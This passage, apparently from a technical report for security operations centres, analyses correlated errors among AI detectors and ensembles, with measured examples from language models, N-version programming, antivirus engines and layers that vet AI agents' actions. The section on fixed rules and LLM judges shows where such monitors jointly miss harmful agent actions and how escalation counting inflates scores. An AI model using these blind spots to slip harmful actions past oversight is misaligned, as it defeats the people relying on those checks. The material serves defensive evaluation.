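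Field data suggest that the checklist values are too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They recommend fractions from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with the 5% to 7% assumed in an industry handbook. Their numbers are uncertain too, since some installations had no common-cause failures of a given type and others had a great many. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites older data ranging from 7% to 40%. At fractions of that size, each component in a two-of-three system has to fail less than about 0.5% of the time to keep the system's failure probability below 0.1%, compared with 1.8% if failures were independent.

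Littlewood also doubts that the fraction stays constant as components improve. If extra testing mostly removes faults that affect only one component, common faults will make up a growing share of the faults that remain. Someone who measured *c* on weak components and applied it to strong ones would then underestimate how often the strong ones fail together.

For similar reasons, the standard's 1–10% is a poor guide to AI models. IEC (2010) describes the method as one for hardware-related common-cause failures, and questions about cables do not show whether two models learned from the same data. Hauge and colleagues' distinction between root causes and coupling factors applies better to AI models. Sand in a pipe is a root cause of valve failure, and having two similar valves in that pipe is the coupling factor that makes both fail. For detectors, a new attack technique might be the root cause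 and training on the same old samples the coupling factor. A SOC has some control over how similar its detectors are, though none over what attackers invent.

### Attacks that every model misses

The common-shock model extends the idea of a common cause to any number of models. A share *π* of attacks gets past every model, and each model misses any other attack independently, with probability *a*. For *N* models,

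miss rate of one model = *π* + (1 − *π*)*a*

joint miss rate = *π* + (1 − *π*)*a*ᴺ

Adding models shrinks *a*ᴺ towards zero but leaves *π* unchanged, so the joint miss rate never falls below *π*. Missing data can create this lower limit. The campus network monitor described earlier cannot read encrypted traffic, so if the only sign of an attack is in the encrypted content, no model that relies on that monitor can detect it, whoever built the model.

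In the shared example, let *π* be 5%, a value chosen for illustration. Each model still misses 10% of attacks, so *a* is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. Half of each model's misses are on attacks that fool every model, so the common-cause fraction is 50%. Two models both miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3% of attacks, and the formula for two layers gives a pairwise correlation of about 0.47.

Models can also share false alarms. Suppose all three models flag the same 2.5% of harmless alerts, such as those from an unusual nightly backup, and each raises its other false alarms independently. Each model's false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

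| Rule | Attacks missed a day, independent errors | Attacks missed a day, shared errors | False alarms a day, independent errors | False alarms a day, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 10 | 10 | 495 | 495 |
| Any one of three flags | 0.1 | 5.0 | 1,412 | 971 |
| At least two of three flag | 2.8 | 5.8 | 72 | 266 |
| All three flag | 27.1 | 19.2 | 1 | 248 |

The any-one rule is affected most, missing 50 times as many attacks as before. Adding a second model cuts misses from 10 a day to 5.3, and adding a third cuts them to 5.0. Further models have almost no effect. By Yang's measure, explained in a later section, the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

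Requiring all three models to flag an alert no longer removes nearly every false alarm, because the models now make many of the same mistakes. Under the two-of-three vote, the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks drops from 58% to 26%. That vote still produces clearly fewer false alarms and missed attacks than a single model.

Shared errors also change which rule is worth using. With independent errors, acting on a single flag was worthwhile if a miss did at least 496 times as much harm as a false alarm. With shared errors, the alerts flagged by exactly one model include only 0.75 attacks a day and about 705 harmless alerts, so a miss has to do at least about 940 times as much harm. A SOC that chose the any-one rule because it assumed independent errors could be using hours of analysts' time on alerts that hardly ever contain an attack the vote would have missed.

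### A ceiling on every combination

No rule for combining models' answers can catch an attack that every model misses. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states this as a theorem about any vote, router or cascade that always outputs one of its members' answers. The accuracy of such a system cannot exceed 1 minus the joint failure rate, which is the share of cases where every member is wrong.

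The proof takes one line: when every member is wrong, every answer the system could pick is wrong.

A perfect selector, which always picked a correct member if there was one, would reach the ceiling. The most that any such system can gain over its best member is therefore the best member's error rate minus the joint failure rate. Chen acknowledges that the ceiling is an old result from research on combining classifiers. The paper's contribution is to apply it to language models and turn it into a test that a buyer can run before building a router.

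In the example with shared errors, no combination of the three models can catch more than 95 of the day's 100 attacks. The any-one rule reaches that limit but produces 971 false alarms. Counting both missed attacks and false alarms, all three models are wrong on about 253 of the 10,000 alerts, so the ceiling on accuracy is 97.5%. A single model is right on 94.95% of alerts and the two-of-three vote on 97.3%. A perfect router would get only about 19 more alerts right each day than the vote.

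A low joint failure rate means that a system's best possible performance is high, but it does not help the system reach that performance, because a router still has to match each alert to the right model.

The theorem also does not cover a system that can give a verdict none of its members gave. A model that examines the evidence directly can flag an alert that all the others cleared, and so can an analyst with the power to override. Either one is in effect another member, and the ceiling then depends on how often all the members, including the new one, are wrong together. An analyst who works from the same incomplete logs as the models may raise the ceiling very little.

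### What pairwise correlation leaves out

People who compare models often report the average correlation between pairs. The miss rates and the correlation determine the joint miss rate exactly for two models, through the first formula in this section, but not for three or more. Chen proves this with an example that works like three coins.

Let heads mean that a model fails, and toss two fair coins. There are three ways to produce the third result:

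- Toss a third fair coin. All three models fail with probability 1/8.
- Make the third model fail exactly when one of the first two fails and the other does not. All three can never fail together, so the probability is 0.
- Make the third model fail exactly when the first two have the same result. All three fail whenever the first two do, so the probability is 1/4.

In all three versions, each model fails half the time and any two models fail independently, so someone who looked only at pairs could not tell the versions apart. Yet the ceiling on accuracy would be 87.5% in the first, 100% in the second and 75% in the third.

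The gap can be much larger with more models. In the shared example, 5% of attacks fool every model, each model misses 10% and the pairwise correlation is 0.47. A different set of models would have the same miss rate and correlation if every model caught the same 81% of attacks and independently missed each of the others with a probability of about 53%. Under the any-one rule, three models from the first set miss 5.0 attacks a day and three from the second miss 2.8. With ten models, the first set still misses 5.0 a day, but the second misses about one a month.

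A common way to estimate how often all the models fail together is to assume that a single, normally distributed difficulty factor links them, and to fit its strength to the pairwise data. Chen shows that if some attacks fool every model, this estimate is exact for two models but eventually falls further and further below the true rate as models are added. The estimate shrinks towards zero, while the true rate levels off at *π*, the share of attacks that fool every model. The method therefore makes a large ensemble look safer than it is. Chen's measurements on 67 language models also found more joint failures than the method predicted.

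To estimate how often models fail together, evaluators can count the cases on which every model fails. This requires a test set with known answers and every model's verdict on each case. Joint failures may be rare, so the estimate needs a confidence interval. If three detectors all miss the same five of 100 test attacks, an exact 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. With 25 joint misses in 500 attacks, it narrows to roughly 3% to 7%. Neither interval covers attacks unlike those in the test set, and the detectors may share undiscovered blind spots for such attacks.

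## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Several research groups have given many models the same test cases and counted their shared failures. In nearly every comparison, models fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. The overlap is rarely complete, and how much it hurts an ensemble depends on the task and on how good each model is. Most of the tests used exam questions or programming problems rather than security alerts.

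### Picking the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison. It covered 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

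Random choice is a low baseline, because exam writers include tempting wrong answers that would mislead people too. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. It has no equivalent for detectors with only two possible verdicts, because two such detectors that both miss an attack have necessarily given the same wrong answer.

Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on HELM. A shared architecture added about 8 points on the Hugging Face questions. Accurate models also agreed on their errors more than weak ones did, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A SOC that buys the two most accurate models from different vendors may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

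Agreement was higher still in a test of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Forecasting studies also report high correlations, some of which are hard to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The errors of different models correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters.

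That formula raises the correlation because every model's error on a question is calculated from the same outcome. Suppose yes and no are equally common, and two forecasters give unrelated random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors would still correlate at 0.86. So the 0.77 is weak evidence that the three models share a bias.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined a similar problem using rough numerical estimates. The errors depended partly on the size of the true value, which is the same for every model. After the researchers removed that trend, the average errors of different models still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Single estimates from different models correlated at 0.59. At a correlation of 0.59, 30 estimates carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

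### Questions that defeat every model

For an ensemble, the more important number is how often every model is wrong at once, because no vote or router can then select a correct answer. Chen counted such failures among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 (5.2%) of 330 questions from MATH-500, a mathematics test in which models have to write out the answer. Chen also estimated this rate from the correlations between pairs of models and got only 2.1%. Giving every pair its own correlation raised the estimate to just 2.3%.

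Seventeen is a small number of questions, and the 95% interval for the joint failure rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. But two more tests gave similar results. All 67 models failed on 13 of 298 questions in a harder mathematics set, and all 18 models tested on competitive programming failed on five of 63 problems. In both tests, the pairwise correlations predicted fewer joint failures than occurred.

Multiple-choice questions gave a very different result. Chen had 52 models answer 130 graduate-level science questions, and at least one model got each of them right. Then Chen asked the questions again without the options. This time every model was wrong on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%, with an interval from 6.2% to 22.0%. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. (A panel of five language models graded the written answers, so a few of the ten may be grading errors.)

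Guessing probably explains much of the difference. With four options, a model that guesses at random has a one-in-four chance of being right, so among 52 models at least one is very likely to pick the right option. A lucky guess raises the highest score an ensemble could reach, but it doesn't improve the ensemble's actual performance because nothing distinguishes it from the wrong answers. On the science questions, the best model was right 84.6% of the time, while a perfect selector would have been right every time. That 15-point gap is hard to close. When Chen trained routers on a different set of questions to choose which model to trust, the best router captured about 9% of the possible gain, and even that could have been chance.

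Security detectors can make the same mistake when they have too little evidence to choose between "harmless" and "harmful". They don't choose at random in such cases, because their designers have usually set them to default to one verdict. If several detectors all default to "harmless", an attack that leaves little evidence gets past all of them.

Comparing models' written answers can reveal mistakes, because two wrong answers can differ. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations. The models' failures correlated at about 0.40 to 0.65, but they often made different kinds of error. One question asked what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. Three of the five models got it wrong, and each gave a different amount, so comparing the answers would have revealed a problem. Comparing two detectors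 gives no such warning when both clear an attack, because their outputs are the same.

The benchmark probably exaggerates how often the models fail. Most of the people who wrote it work for the company whose online calculators supplied the questions, and they marked an answer wrong if even its last displayed digit differed from the calculator's.

### Several programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separate teams make different mistakes. Without communicating, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to authorise a missile launch. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it was run on a million random inputs.

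*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that the program versions were individually very reliable, but the number of inputs on which more than one failed was well above what independence would predict. Some supporters of redundant programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that critics had misdescribed their work.

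Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and test software (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On the million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

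Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed on an average of 131 across all 17,296 possible trios.

One bad program accounts for much of that improvement. It failed on 10,469 inputs, which is more than half of all the failures behind the average of 387. Without it, the average would be about 173. A vote easily removes errors that only one program makes, so it removed most of this program's failures.

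Majority voting did little to reduce the errors that many programs shared. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs, and two others failing together on ten more. In that case, any trio with at least two of those 18 programs fails on all 419 inputs. About 31% of trios fit that description, and they account for nearly all of the average of 131 failures per trio that remain after voting.

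Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. A single program passed every remaining test in 88% of cases, a vote of three programs in 90%, and a vote of five in 91%. The vote of five achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, but only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made hardly any difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution.

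That study's benchmark for independence assumes that all tests of a given problem are equally hard. Some tests are harder than others, so part of the shortfall is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, in which hard cases are enough to make failures coincide.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues compared which wrong option two models chose when both were wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues compared which tests two programs failed. In the programming tasks, weak models shared simple faults that the strongest ones avoided. On one problem, 254 solutions failed because they used a method that was too slow for large inputs, and four of the 12 models wrote 209 of those solutions. A SOC cannot tell from either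 result whether two strong detectors will miss the same attacks.

### Better than the average member, worse than the best

A vote can look like a success or a failure depending on the comparison. The three studies below report enough to make both comparisons.

| Study and measure | Average member | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues, questions right | 74.6% | 84.3% (15 models) | 90.5% |
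| Nogueira and colleagues, reliability | 0.88 | 0.91 (five programs) | 0.98 |
| Ron and colleagues, failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 (three programs) | 0 |

In each case the vote did better than the average member and worse than the best one. Voting therefore helps someone who doesn't know which model is best, but once testing has identified the best model, using it alone would work better than a majority vote. Nogueira and colleagues found no combination that beat their best model. Even the most reliable pair of models reached only 0.97.

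Manrique and colleagues correctly blame correlated errors for the poor result of their vote, but the differences in accuracy between the models also mattered. The vote scored six points below the best model because the weaker models were wrong together often enough to outvote it. The 15 models scored between 57.7% and 90.5%, and if models with those scores had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. If all the models had been equally good, shared errors would mostly have reduced the gain from voting, and would not normally have put the vote so far behind the best model.

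Chen tested the effect of unequal members using all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard set of questions, and 2 points less accurate on an easier one. Groups whose errors were less correlated seemed to do slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

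Chen then chose six models of similar ability, with accuracies from 74% to 86.5%. Among these, three different models beat three separate answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. The gain ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points depending on how Chen split the data. The gain on mathematics questions was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

This experiment compared different models with repeated answers from one model, a fairly weak baseline. Errors correlated at 0.80 across the repeated answers and at 0.42 across the different models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model traded in a simulated betting market and contributed about as much as 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy working alone (70.2%).

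The earlier security examples fit the same pattern. Voting helped Bai and colleagues' three malware classifiers, which were about equally good, but adding weaker spam filters hurt Salman and colleagues' majority vote. Choosing members for diversity can help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), ensembles chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable ensembles on all ten benchmarks. A later section covers how to choose members.

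### False alarms and misses in attack investigation

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, the study closest to SOC work, seems at first to show that models make different mistakes. Its five models raised 37 false alarms on raw security logs, but only one of these came from more than one model, so requiring two models to agree would have removed the other 36.

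That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the errors were independent. The logs had so many lines that unrelated errors would almost never have coincided. In the search for stolen data, for example, the five models raised 20 false alarms in about 50,000 lines of raw logs. If these had been scattered at random, the expected number of coincidences would have been 0.003.

The overlap was larger when the models had to decide whether a whole segment of a log showed an attack, a task closer to alert triage. The researchers first condensed the logs into lists of which process had acted on which file or connection. On 145 harmless segments from a public dataset, two Gemini models each wrongly flagged about 80%, and the other three models flagged between 8% and 17%. If the models had made errors independently at those rates, about three segments would have drawn false alarms from at least four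 of the five models, but 14 did.

Across all the tasks with condensed logs, four or more models shared 19 false alarms, while 350 came from only one or two models. The researchers read the models' explanations for the 19 and found that in 18 cases the models relied heavily on names that sounded suspicious. One of these alarms was for a scheduled task called "clear_logs", which several models took for an intruder covering their tracks. A SOC with many scripts named like that could get the same false alarms from every model it buys.

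One of the study's datasets contained 19 connections through which an intruder moved from one machine to another. The five models found 3, 7, 1, 1 and 6 of them. Even if no two models found the same connection, they found only 18 in total, so all five missed at least one. If their errors were independent, all five would have missed about six. Models that find so few of the connections share many misses whether or not their errors are correlated.

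A rule that required two models to agree would have caught at most nine of the 19, so although it works well against scattered false alarms, it could be disastrous here. The difference is not surprising, because a model can raise a false alarm over any of thousands of harmless lines, and different models tend to flag different ones. An attack, however, may leave only a few traces, and every model has to recognise the same ones.

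That makes 1 in 37 a poor guide to how often models will miss the same attack. The count is also small and comes from an artificial test, in which the researchers staged the attacks in the raw logs and no attacker tried to deceive a language model.

### Where the overlap comes from

Many researchers suspect that models make the same mistakes because developers build them in similar ways. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) found that no ensemble significantly beat a single fine-tuned model, and attributed this to the models' shared architecture, training objectives and web training text. Spiro lists similar causes and adds training on human feedback, which may push models towards the same habits. Neither study separated the effects of these causes.

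Models from the same family usually fail together only modestly more often than models from different families, which suggests that a shared origin is not the main cause. In Chen's mixed set of questions, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. In the study of numerical estimates, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. Manrique and colleagues found that models of similar ability gave similar answers, and that the vendor mattered little. One Claude model resembled a Gemini model more than it resembled another Claude model.

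Even where mixing families reduces the correlation between models' errors, it may not prevent many joint failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models from five families on false statements. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to detect whether the model treated a statement as true. Errors correlated at 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, it was higher for mixed pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

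Under the two-layer formula in the last section, the joint error rate depends on each model's own error rate as well as on the correlation. The models' own error rates varied widely, and the share of false statements that both models in a pair accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. For a SOC, replacing a weak detector with a better one may therefore reduce joint errors more than replacing it with an equally weak one from another vendor.

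Models from different vendors can be closely related. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no published connection between the two. Such a match is hard to explain unless the models share some component, and a customer who bought both as independent checks would have had no warning of the overlap.

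None of these comparisons can rule out the influence of text that every company uses, because comparing vendors would not reveal whether all the models learned from the same web pages. Spiro offers one hint that such text matters. Across five subject areas, human forecasters' average errors before the launch of ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. The models may have picked up human biases from what people wrote. But the comparison covers only five subject areas, and the result falls just short of statistical significance.

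Shared training cannot fully explain joint failures, because Knight and Leveson's students had no such training and their programs still failed together. The mistakes made by Ron and colleagues' agents show how such joint failures happen. Two of the program's 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents wrote programs that calculated the circle passing through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so these programs wrongly reported that the points did not fit. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several agent tools. The joint failures of the students' programs also clustered in geometric calculations.

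Chen's results on science questions support the same conclusion. Removing the answer options raised the number of questions that every model got wrong from none to ten of 79, even though the models' training had not changed. Joint failure rates therefore depend on the task as well as the models, and a SOC cannot assume that a rate measured on one type of alert will hold for another. Difficult inputs also increased the overlap in Nogueira and colleagues' tests. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 72% on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed.

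Another possible cause is an unclear task. The missile program's specification doesn't say whether to measure an angle directly or to calculate it from the angle that completes the full turn. Both methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the choice can change the output in borderline cases. Some programs written with a Gemini model failed for this reason, but it was a minor cause. The circle mistake was far more common, and that part of the specification was difficult but not ambiguous.

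Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems with precise statements and one correct behaviour, and the programs still failed together, so ambiguity can add to the overlap in failures but is not necessary for it. Memorised solutions are also an unlikely cause, because a program copied from a correct solution would have passed the tests, and a manual review of about 650 faulty programs found mostly errors of reasoning. Programs that fail tests in different ways can still share a flaw. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, where the answer depended on the layout.

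Some apparent joint failures come from faults in the test. Manrique and colleagues examined the five questions that all 15 models got wrong. One referred to a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. The correct answer to the remaining two was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid. Grading errors can also distort results. Chen replaced a grading program that misread long answers, which changed one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

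Security data has the same problem, because analysts often disagree about what counts as an attack. Of the 19 false alarms that four or more models shared in the log study, the researchers found four that another security team might reasonably have investigated. In one, someone had switched off system integrity checks, which the dataset's creators had labelled harmless. When every model disagrees with a label, a SOC should have an analyst check the label before recording the disagreement as a shared blind spot.

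## What a second detector adds in a security pipeline

A SOC considering buying a second detector needs to know how many attacks it would catch that the first one misses. A few researchers have run different security tools on the same attacks, which provides evidence on this that tests with exam questions and programming problems can't. Their results suggest that a less accurate detector can be the better purchase if it works differently from the first. That advantage may disappear if an attacker knows which detectors are in use.

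### Intrusion detectors and antivirus engines

Security specialists have often been sceptical of redundancy, arguing that an attacker who can defeat one system can defeat two copies of it. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, answered that this depends on the attack. Guessing a different password for each of 13 servers takes about 13 times as much work as guessing one, but once an attacker finds a flaw in software that all 13 run, attacking them all takes hardly more work than attacking one.

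They also took the covariance formula for programs built by different methods and applied it to pairs of intrusion detectors. The two best detectors do not necessarily make the best pair, because the pair's miss rate also depends on how far their misses overlap. Nobody can know a detector's miss rate on every conceivable attack, so Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring it for each type of attack. If *w* is the share of attacks that belong to a type, and *a* and *b* are the two detectors' miss rates on that type, then

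joint miss rate = Σ *wab*, summed over all types

This holds if, within each type, at least one of the two detectors is about equally likely to miss every attack. Suppose again that half of the attacks arrive by email and half use stolen passwords, and that a SOC can choose between three detectors:

| Detector or pair | Email attacks missed | Password attacks missed | All attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
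| A | 2% | 14% | 8% |
| B | 4% | 14% | 9% |
| C | 18% | 4% | 11% |
| A and B | 0.08% | 1.96% | 1.02% |
| A and C | 0.36% | 0.56% | 0.46% |

A and B are the best two detectors individually, but A and C together miss less than half as many attacks as A and B. Choosing A and C is safe even if the formula's condition fails, because a pair can't miss more attacks of any type than its better member for that type. A and C therefore miss at most 3% of all attacks, however much their misses overlap. The limit for A and B is 8%, the same as A's miss rate alone.

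Researchers have been able to measure how much antivirus engines overlap because the website VirusTotal scans any file with dozens of vendors' engines. Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues began a series of these studies with *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) took the analysis further in *Diversity for Security*, using 1,599 malware samples that decoy machines had collected in 2008. They looked at how 32 engines classified each sample every day for up to 30 days. They excluded the six engines that missed more than 10% of the submissions, because adding almost any second engine would have improved on those engines' results.

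None of the other 26 engines caught every sample every day, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs (25%) and 52% of the possible trios did. No sample got past more than 14 engines on the same day, so any 15 of them together would have caught everything.

Those figures look impressive partly because the engines were already very good at this task. The best one failed on one of 1,599 samples, so any engine that always caught that sample formed a perfect pair with it. The samples also came from one kind of attack, and the test covered only the part of each product that matches files to known patterns.

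A second engine also shortened the time a machine would have been exposed to new malware. Vendors took different numbers of days to recognise the same sample, and a customer with two engines has to wait only for the faster vendor. Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, repeated the work with 922 samples from August 2012 and the best 35 of 42 engines, and got broadly consistent results. They also found that some engines stopped detecting malware they had previously caught, including one that did so with 139 samples. A vendor may do this on purpose, by deleting a pattern that causes false alarms. A second engine also gives some protection against these lost detections.

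Neither study measured false alarms, because every file in both was malicious. The benefit of adding engines is therefore much better documented than any false alarms they add.

### Fixed rules and AI judges on the same actions

In October 2026, Yang made a similar comparison for layers that check AI agents' actions. An agent with access to a company's tools can delete a database or publish a password in one step, so some organisations check each action before it runs.

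Yang collected 1,119 proposed actions with known right answers. A system should block 560 of them, allow 379, and only give a warning for the other 180. Of the five layers, one was a set of 174 fixed rules that each look for a pattern in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

The judges based on Claude Opus and Claude Haiku each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. (For part of the test, the service supplied a different version of Opus from the one requested, as the next section explains.) If their misses were independent, Haiku would have caught about 53 of the 59 actions that Opus missed, but it caught only 30. The fixed rules missed more harmful actions overall, 13.4%, but caught 52 of the 59 that Opus missed.

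| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (Opus and Haiku) | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a judge (Opus) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

All six pairs of judges missed significantly more actions together than independent judges would have, while none of the four pairs that combined rules with a judge did. Using a judge from another vendor made little difference. A fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, overlapped with the other four about as much as Anthropic's models overlapped with one another.

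The explanation may be that a fixed pattern and a language model fail for different reasons, but harder cases alone can also make judges fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs. Yang could not separate that effect from a weakness that language models share. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' extra joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it.

The result for the rules is also less certain than the table suggests, because it rests on only seven joint misses. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Before collecting most of the judges' verdicts, Yang decided to call two layers independent only if a miss by one changed the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs met that standard. The data are consistent with independence but do not establish it.

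The test also favored the rules. Yang built the system they belong to, and its developers had tuned the rules on one of the three sets of actions and patched them after seeing failures on another. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of those two sets. In the third set, which mostly covers cloud services and similar infrastructure, they missed 46 of 87, or 53%. A second layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the first layer misses, even if the two fail independently.

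Of 558 risky command scripts that another team had written, the rules missed 431 and the three judges tested each missed between 336 and 407. Pairing the rules with a judge still came closer to independence than pairing two judges, but only about halfway to it.

Combining independent detectors can also add false alarms. In a sample of 246 harmless actions, the rules raised 17 false alarms, and each of the four main judges shared at most one of them. If a flag from either layer is enough to block an action, almost all of the rules' false alarms add to those the judge already raises.

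### How many layers is a stack worth?

Yang summarises these overlaps as the number of independent layers that would miss as much as the real stack does. Let *g* be the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(*m*₁*m*₂). If *n* independent layers each missed a share *g* of attacks, together they would miss *g*ⁿ. Setting that equal to the measured joint miss rate and solving for *n* gives

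equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

For the two judges, *g* is 0.105 and ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the pair is worth about 1.3 independent layers. For the rules and the Opus judge, *g* is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119 and ln(0.0125)/ln(0.119) is about 2.1, so that pair is worth about two. The count can slightly exceed 2 because the layers can overlap a little less than chance would predict. Across all the pairs, it ranged from 1.2 to 1.6 for two judges and from 1.8 to 2.1 for rules and a judge.

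The lowest possible count is 1 only if the layers are equally accurate. For the earlier pair that misses 10% and 30% of attacks and overlaps completely, *g* is 0.173 and the count is 1.3, the same as for Yang's two judges, although the second layer adds nothing. In general,

lowest possible count = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(*g*)

A count therefore means little without this minimum. Yang also tested a simple list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 86% of harmful actions. Paired with a judge, the list scored between 1.91 and 1.97, but this is unimpressive because the minimum for those pairs is at least 1.83. The minimum is 1.0 for the two judges in the table and 1.06 for the rules and Opus, so their counts do reflect a real difference in overlap.

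### Whether an escalation counts as a catch

Yang's layers could allow an action, warn about it, block it or flag it for human review. In the figures so far, an action flagged for review counts as caught. But Yang had no human reviewers, and without reviewers, flagging an action doesn't stop it.

Whether escalations count as catches or misses matters because the judges escalated at very different rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other judges each escalated between 2 and 17. GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% of harmful actions and was by far the most accurate judge if escalations count as catches, but it missed 9.8% and its accuracy was ordinary if they count as misses.

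Yang lists four other conclusions that changed with it:

- GPT-5.5's misses seemed only weakly correlated with those of the other judges, at 0.15 to 0.25. With escalations counted as misses, the correlations were all at least 0.33.
- As a fourth judge, it seemed to catch 21 harmful actions that the three Anthropic models missed. Eight of those were escalations.
- Mixing vendors seemed to make pairs of judges noticeably more independent. About half of that advantage disappeared.
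- Pairs of rules and a judge were significantly better than pairs of judges in 6 of 12 comparisons. That rose to all 12.

Yang describes all five as reversals, though some are changes of degree. All five had made the judge that escalated most look better than it was. A vendor could benefit from this unintentionally, since a detector that escalates whenever it is unsure will score very well on any test that counts escalation as success. The right count depends on whether people examine the escalated cases and how well they judge them, so Yang recommends reporting both counts.

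### Better rules that caught nothing new

Buyers usually compare detectors by their individual error rates. Yang tested whether those rates predict what a detector adds by forming every stack of three from the four main judges and counting the harmful actions that each stack missed but a further layer caught. The four stacks missed between 19 and 32 of the 560 actions when escalations were counted as misses.

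| Added layer | Its own miss rate | Extra catches, all four stacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Fixed rules with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| The fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The fixed rules and the fourth judge were about equally accurate, but the rules caught about four times as many of the actions that had got past three judges. In fact, the rules and any single judge together missed between 7 and 14 actions, fewer than the 19 that got past all four judges. (When escalations count as catches, the advantage shrinks to 31 extra catches against 21, and most of the rules' 31 come from the one stack without GPT-5.5.)

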